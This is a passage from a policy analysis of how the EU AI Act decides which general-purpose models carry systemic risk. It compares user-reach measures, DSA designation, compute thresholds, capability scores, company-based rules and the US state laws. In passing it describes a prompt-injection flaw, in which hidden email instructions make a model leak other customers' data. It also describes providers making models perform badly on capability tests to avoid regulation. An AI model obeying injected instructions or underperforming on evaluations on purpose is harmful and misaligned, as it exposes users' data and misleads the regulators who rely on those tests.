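Two user thresholds would need to be set. The first determines which companies must report. According to the study, it would probably be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The second, probably in the millions, is the number of users at which a model's reach counts as a source of systemic risk. Since nobody has the data to set either threshold yet, reporting would begin several months before the Commission chose them. The minimum number of requests for someone to count as a user should be above one, to exclude people who tried a model once, but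 low enough to include casual users.

The study leaves open a legal gap in the plan. The plan's "providers" include cloud companies and app operators that only offer someone else's model. The Act defines the term more narrowly, so the Commission may need new legislation to demand monthly figures from these companies.

Reach can also fall as quickly as it rises. The study envisages monthly reassessment, but under the Act a designated provider must wait six months before requesting one. Unlike training compute, reach is known only after release.

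### Whether the extra duties would help

Röttger and colleagues ask whether classifying a model because of its reach would reduce the harm. They checked the third draft of the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance. Its four main risks all came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes appeared only as additional risks to consider. Röttger and colleagues still found most of the commitments general enough to cover bias, since a provider could test for it and include the results in its report on the model.

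The final Code gives less support to the view that wide use is enough. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, it names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but the Code treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and dependence on reach as only a contributing one. The provider of a model without such capabilities could therefore consider the risk of bias and conclude that it isn't systemic.

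The four duties of Article 55 would help to different degrees:

- Evaluation could include tests for bias. However, adversarial testing looks for what a model does under attack, and bias appears in ordinary answers.
- Risk assessment at the level of the whole Union fits best, because small effects on many people become visible only at that level.
- Incident reporting would help little with bias, which rarely produces a single event to report. It would be useful if a fault affected many products at once.
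- Cybersecurity matters less as protection against theft, since a thief gains little from a mediocre model. It matters more as protection against tampering, because an attacker who altered the model could affect every product that uses it.

Some of the cost would be avoidable, because the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows less advanced methods where these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A few inexpensive tests might be enough to rule out weapons risks. But the chapter covers models, not the systems built on them. A company can cause the same harm by giving a model biased instructions, which the model's provider may never see.

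Röttger and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether to count a model's reach. Doing so would burden more companies and might distract from the most severe risks. The AI Office would need expertise in social harms as well as security. Some countries also see bias as a political issue rather than a technical one.

### The Digital Services Act and its 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, already uses reach as its main test. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the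 DSA* that no other AI chatbot had been designated before it.

OpenAI's published user figures show how quickly a service can pass the threshold. The earliest two below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), the fourth from Stanciuc and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page:

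| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

These figures are for a service, and OpenAI says they count users of ChatGPT's search features. They don't show how many people use each model, and Röttger and colleagues found very little public information on this for any developer. But if only one in 50 of ChatGPT's current EU users chose an older model, that model would have 3.7 million EU users, enough for a threshold in the millions.

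The AI Act's figure of 10,000 counts businesses, so it is not directly comparable with 45 million people. If 10,000 shops each had a chatbot serving 100 different people a month, they would have a million users in total, and if each served 4,500, they would have 45 million. Under the Digital Markets Act, a platform must have both 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users to meet the user threshold. The AI Act's drafters may have borrowed the 10,000 figure from there, but they left out the 45 million figure and the requirement that the businesses be active.

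The two laws also give their user thresholds different weight. Under the DSA, passing 45 million users leads to designation if the service is of a type the law covers, while under the AI Act, 10,000 business users count toward only one of seven criteria. Whether a service is of a covered type can also be disputed. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman said that whether the DSA covers language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis, The Star reported.

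The DSA is better suited to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. It requires companies to assess effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' wellbeing, and this duty isn't limited to the most advanced services or to effects on the market. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model is part of a service with these DSA duties, the corresponding AI Act duties count as fulfilled unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Designating one of ChatGPT's weaker models because of bias would therefore add little for people who use it in ChatGPT.

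The DSA fills only part of the gap, because it covers the service but not the same model inside a bank's software. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the DSA as concerned with "horizontal" spread from user to user, and the AI Act with "vertical" spread from a model into the products built on it. The number of business users is a rough but reasonable measure of vertical spread.

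### An old, cheap model in thousands of products

Suppose a company trained a small language model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. The model is now less capable than every leading model, but 12,000 EU businesses pay to use it through an API, mostly to sort emails and answer customers. Each business's product has 1,500 monthly users.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission would presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market. The provider could reply that many of its customers hardly use the model, or use it only for trivial tasks. The model's size, compute and benchmark scores would count against designation. If systemic risk requires frontier capabilities, the Commission could not designate the model.

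The JRC study's method could miss the same model. The products have 18 million users in total, but if only companies with more than 5,000 users had to report, none of the 12,000 businesses would, and the official count would be just the 12,000 API customers. If 12 large companies served the same 18 million people, all of them would report and the model would pass any threshold below 18 million. But the Annex XIII presumption would not apply, because the model would have only 12 business users. The Commission would need both measures to catch both cases.

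Double counting is another problem. The study expects it to have a negligible effect, but someone who uses three of these products would be counted three times if all three reported their users, so 18 million reported users could be only 6 million people.

Bias would be a weak reason to designate this model, since it mostly sorts emails. A shared security flaw would be a better reason. Suppose that hidden instructions in an email could make the model reveal other customers' data. The flaw would exist in 12,000 products, and testing and incident reports could help find and fix it. This risk could affect the market and spread through the value chain, as Article 3(65) requires, but it would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Article also requires. A court that read this last requirement strictly would probably annul the designation.

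A model's reach could also matter above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission might try to designate a widely used model even after its provider has rebutted the compute presumption.

### Open weights and users nobody can count

If the company had published the model's weights, many of the model's users would be impossible to count, because a business can download the files and run them on its own computers without registering with anyone. The presumption depends on the number of "registered" business users, so a model used by 50,000 companies might never trigger it. The Commission could still find that the model had a high impact, but it would have to prove this without the presumption.

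Download counts would be a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, or its automated systems may download the same files a thousand times for a product with no users. Thousands of people may also publish modified versions, and Annex XIII does not specify whether users of those versions count towards the original model's total.

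Röttger and colleagues would collect user figures from the cloud companies and apps that offer the model. They leave out people who run a model only for themselves, since these are unlikely to number in the millions. Businesses that run it for their staff or customers would have to report if they had enough users, but the Commission would first have to know they existed. The resulting count would be a minimum, and it would miss the most users for models that run mostly on companies' own machines.

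Designation would also come too late for the copies already in use. If the provider found a serious bias or security flaw, it could publish a corrected version and warn the users it knew about. Other users would keep running the old version until they heard of the problem and replaced it themselves.

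## Other ways to draw the line

Article 3(64) compares models with the best ones available at the time, so a compute threshold used as a proxy for that test has to rise as the best models improve. Heim and Koessler drew this conclusion in 2024, arguing that the Act targets models at and above the frontier, whereas the 2023 US executive order targeted only models above it.

The Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the dispute is over what should replace it. The table compares six designs on four points: whether the threshold moves with the frontier, whether a provider can know in advance if its model will be covered, how a company could game the rule, and whether dangerous models stay covered once more capable ones exist.

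| Design | Follows the frontier? | Known in advance? | How to game it | Keeps overtaken models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed number (10^26 FLOP) | For a year or two | Yes | Stay just below it | Only those above 10^26 |
| Fraction of the largest run | Yes, in compute | Only while the line is frozen | Hide or announce a huge run | Not for long, unless status is permanent |
| Top 10 to 20 models | Yes, in compute | Roughly | Release more models | No |
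| Capability score with a reference model | If someone updates the reference | Only as a forecast | Do badly on the tests | Until the reference changes |
| Compute filter, then evaluation | If the evaluation does | Only the first stage | Do badly on the tests | If the evaluation measures danger |
| Company-based rule | Roughly | Yes | Split up the company | While the company stays large |

### A higher fixed number

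Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, is the simplest change. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but Grok-3 still would. Providers could still work out before training whether the presumption would apply to their model.

But the new number would also go out of date. It is about a tenth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, while 10^25 is about a hundredth. If the largest runs grow threefold a year, 10^26 will also be a hundredth of the largest after:

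log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would rise tenfold in 1.4 years, so a single tenfold increase in the threshold would postpone the problem until 2028 or early 2029. It would also let a company train a strong model with up to ten times as much compute as it can use now without having to notify anyone.

If a threshold were set in money, the amount of computation needed to reach it would rise a little each year as computation got cheaper. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how California's legislature tried this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics had objected that cheaper computation would bring ever more models above the bill's 10^26 threshold, so an amendment also required training to have cost at least $100 million in compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the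 same money buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 2.5 times as much after three years, but the largest training run would be 27 times as large if it tripled every year.

### A fraction of the largest run

A relative line moves with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* outlines one version. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator notes the largest existing model. A company has extra duties for any model it trains during that period with at least a tenth as much compute. In the paper's median forecasts, about 15 models a year would qualify. A line at about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

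Suppose that six companies each have one large model and that the largest known run took 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The line is at:

0.1 × (2 × 10^27) = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

All six models are above the line. Company A then reveals that it has also trained a model with 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which moves the line to 8 × 10^26.

| Company | Training compute | Line at 2 × 10^26 | Line at 8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (older model) | 2 × 10^27 | In | In |
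| B | 1.2 × 10^27 | In | In |
| C | 9 × 10^26 | In | In |
| D | 7 × 10^26 | In | Out |
| E | 6 × 10^26 | In | Out |
| F | 3 × 10^26 | In | Out |

Three companies lose their extra duties because of Company A's training run, although their own models have not changed. While Company A kept that run secret, the three had duties they would not have had if the line had been set correctly. Counting only models on the market would help with runs that stay in the laboratory, but most developers don't publish the compute of released models either.

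This gives the leader some control over its rivals' duties. It might keep a huge training run secret so that rivals stay regulated, or announce one to free its own older and smaller models from regulation. Erben and colleagues warn of such strategic disclosure.

The Commission knows more about training compute than the public, because providers must report the compute used for models above 10^25 FLOP. But it may not learn about models that aren't offered in the EU. If it published a threshold of exactly one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, anyone could multiply by ten to work out the leading developer's confidential figure.

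Erben and colleagues suggest basing the line on the overall trend among frontier models, which is more robust than a single run. The Commission could, for example, take a tenth of the median of the five largest runs. In the invented case, the median is Company C's 9 × 10^26, so the line starts at 9 × 10^25. After the announcement, Company B's model becomes the median and the line rises to 1.2 × 10^26, an increase of a third instead of fourfold. All six companies keep their duties.

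A threshold that changes every three months would still make planning difficult, because companies plan large training runs months ahead and the threshold could change several times before a run ends. The Commission could lock the threshold for each model when its provider notifies, which would give the provider certainty but leave the standard slightly outdated.

Under a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, overtaken models lose their duties only if the Commission keeps comparing them with the current threshold. If the largest run triples every year, even the largest model falls below the threshold after about two years under repeated comparison. If the Commission compares each model only once, models keep their duties permanently, and the tier fills up with old models again.

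### Aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models

Erben and colleagues would base the threshold on how many models a regulator can examine properly. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The exact number would depend on the market and the regulator's staff. The Commission could rank models by training compute and place the line just below the last one it can evaluate.

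Their framework also requires the line to last until the next review. At the four- to fivefold annual growth they assume, training compute roughly doubles in six months, so a regulator that reviews the threshold twice a year has to allow for a doubling when it sets the number. Other considerations pull in different directions:

- More efficient training is a reason to lower the number.
- Better defences are a reason to raise it, and so are evaluations that keep finding little risk in the models above the line.
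- A sudden change could catch companies in the middle of a run, so Erben and colleagues suggest publishing expected ranges for future thresholds, without making them binding.

They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since this would bring many old models back into scope. They would rather use other powers, such as designation, when frontier abilities spread to smaller models. If efficiency gains made a lower threshold necessary, a regulator could apply it only to models developed after a certain date.

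They tentatively prefer that a permanent expert body carry out the reviews and follow the market continuously. It would respond faster than a committee that meets at fixed intervals, but companies would have less warning of changes. In their summary, they also recommend reviews twice a year. The two ideas are compatible, but either would be hard to carry out quickly under the Act because the Parliament and the Council have months to object to each delegated act.

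It is odd to make a model's systemic-risk status depend on how many staff the AI Office has. If the office doubled its staff, more models could enter the tier without becoming more dangerous. In defence of the idea, Article 3(64) doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, and duties that nobody can supervise protect the public less.

With a fixed number of places, a company's duties would also depend on when its competitors release models. If the limit were 15 and three leading companies each trained five new models, those models could fill every place, and a rival whose model was close behind could lose its duties. Erben and colleagues accept that overtaken models would leave the tier.

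### Capability scores and two-stage rules

A capability score, such as the formula that compares models with GPT-4o, is closer to the legal definition than any compute figure. In the trial data, DeepSeek-V3 scored above GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored below it, although Llama used more than ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. But before training, a provider can only forecast the score, and it can try to lower the score by making its model do badly on the tests.

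Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules triggered by dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. This is a bigger problem for tests of hacking or biology, where the public depends heavily on developers' own research, than for general benchmarks, which companies run for their customers anyway.

Updating the reference model as the leading models improve frees overtaken models from their duties, while keeping it fixed preserves those duties but soon extends them to nearly every serious model. Any single threshold has this conflict, whether it is based on scores or compute. A two-stage rule could avoid it with separate tests for whether a model is among the most advanced and whether it is dangerous.

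*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another. On this view, compute would be only the first stage, used to select models for closer examination.

The Act already uses compute to select models, but it imposes all the duties of Article 55 before anyone has examined the model. Under a two-stage rule, a provider above 10^25 FLOP would first have to notify the Commission, protect the model against theft and run a set of tests. The remaining duties would apply only if the model did well enough on the tests or showed a dangerous ability. The threshold could stay low, because the provider of a weak model would face only a modest burden.

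The three notifications that Erben and colleagues propose would fit this design. The provider would send the first notification three to four weeks before training, the second after training, and the third once the model was final. The first could contain little more than the compute estimate, while the later ones could include real scores.

This design seems to fit the Act's aims best, but the Commission would need to check dozens of sets of results a year, and the EU would probably have to amend Article 55, which applies all its duties together. The design would still miss an efficient model below the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to keep its power to designate such models.

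### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of classifying their models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration. A law could also count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model test.

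Lawmakers could also base the trigger on a company's spending instead of a model's training compute. By one estimate, five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. This group changes more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would have to update the trigger less often. A company also knows its own budget, so it could predict fairly well whether the rules would cover it.

Rules for companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. In another example, a developer has a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. The two could be dangerous together even if each seems acceptable alone.

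The approach avoids arguments about when an update creates a new model. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, whatever it called its models. It would also report any planned change likely to make its models much more capable.

A developer could try to avoid the trigger by spreading its spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

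The more serious weakness is that a rule for the largest developers would miss many dangerous models if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. The rule would not cover a small company that trained an efficient frontier model. It would also stop covering a large company a year or so after its spending fell below the trigger, even if people still used its models.

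The rule deals well with overtaken models as long as the company stays above the trigger, because duties about conduct and security can cover everything the company offers. The EU would need new legislation to adopt such a rule, since Article 51 classifies models rather than companies.

### What California and New York chose

California and New York combine a test for models with a test for companies. California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

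Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of these models have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, which include publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California wanted to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

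| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Legal effect | Presumption that the provider can contest | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who keeps it current | The Commission can change the figure | A state agency reviews the definitions yearly and can recommend changes | A new state office can make rules |
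| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since passed a law with the same compute figure, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives uses it too, as Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

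The state laws are easier to apply than the AI Act because the compute threshold is part of the definition, so a developer does not have to work out which models are the most advanced. But the laws count a poor model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model and exclude an excellent one trained with 9 × 10^25. A model also stays covered after better ones overtake it, as long as the threshold remains the same.

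Revenue is a weaker guide than research spending to which companies are at the frontier. Under a revenue test, the heavier duties would apply to a car maker with $50 billion in sales that trained one mediocre model above the compute threshold, but not to a start-up with $100 million in sales and the best model in the world.

Both states later narrowed their rules. California raised the revenue figure from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original law covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March amendments removed them. That provision could have covered small models that learn from much larger ones and easily fall below a compute threshold.

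California can change its threshold only through new legislation. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York gives regulators direct power to make rules. That power is for implementing the law, though, and may not let them change a figure in it. The EU's method is faster than passing a law, if the Commission uses it.

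Having two separate tests also gives companies two thresholds they could try to stay below. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concerns that developers could stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue makes the second tactic harder.

The US government regularly stops frontier releases without specifying its criteria, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. This lets the government respond to any new danger, but developers cannot know in advance what it will accept.

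### What companies, governments and researchers asked for

In spring 2025, the AI Office invited comments on its planned Guidelines. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the best available measure for legal certainty. It described benchmarks as too immature for deciding which models are general-purpose.

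*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues the case for model providers. It accepted compute as a temporary measure but proposed that the Commission raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It also proposed a capability test as an optional alternative.

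An optional capability test would favour providers, because a company would use it only if its model scored badly. The test could exempt weak models above the compute threshold from the extra obligations, but it would never extend those obligations to strong models below the threshold. Providers can already get much the same result by rebutting the presumption.

The response also proposed a looser test for modified models. A modified model would count as no more capable than the original if it scored no higher in most of the relevant categories. The response suggested six categories, so a model could improve in both autonomy and software engineering and still pass, even though those improvements could make it better at hacking.

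The final Guidelines adopted some of the changes requested in this response. An early plan would have added the original developer's compute to that of a company modifying the model, so even a tiny change could have pushed the total over 10^25 FLOP and made the second company responsible. The response opposed this, and the final text uses the one-third rule instead. The response also requested that compute used to generate synthetic data not be counted, but the Commission accepted this only for publicly accessible data.

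France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption, probably one clearer than the Act's existing procedure. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025.

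Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praises the EU for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. She wants the US Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, develop a definition that changes with the technology and is based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks. Her definition would go further than Article 3(64), which considers how a model ranks against others but not what makes it dangerous.

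Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. A company now planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2027 therefore cannot be sure that the presumption will still cover its model when training ends.
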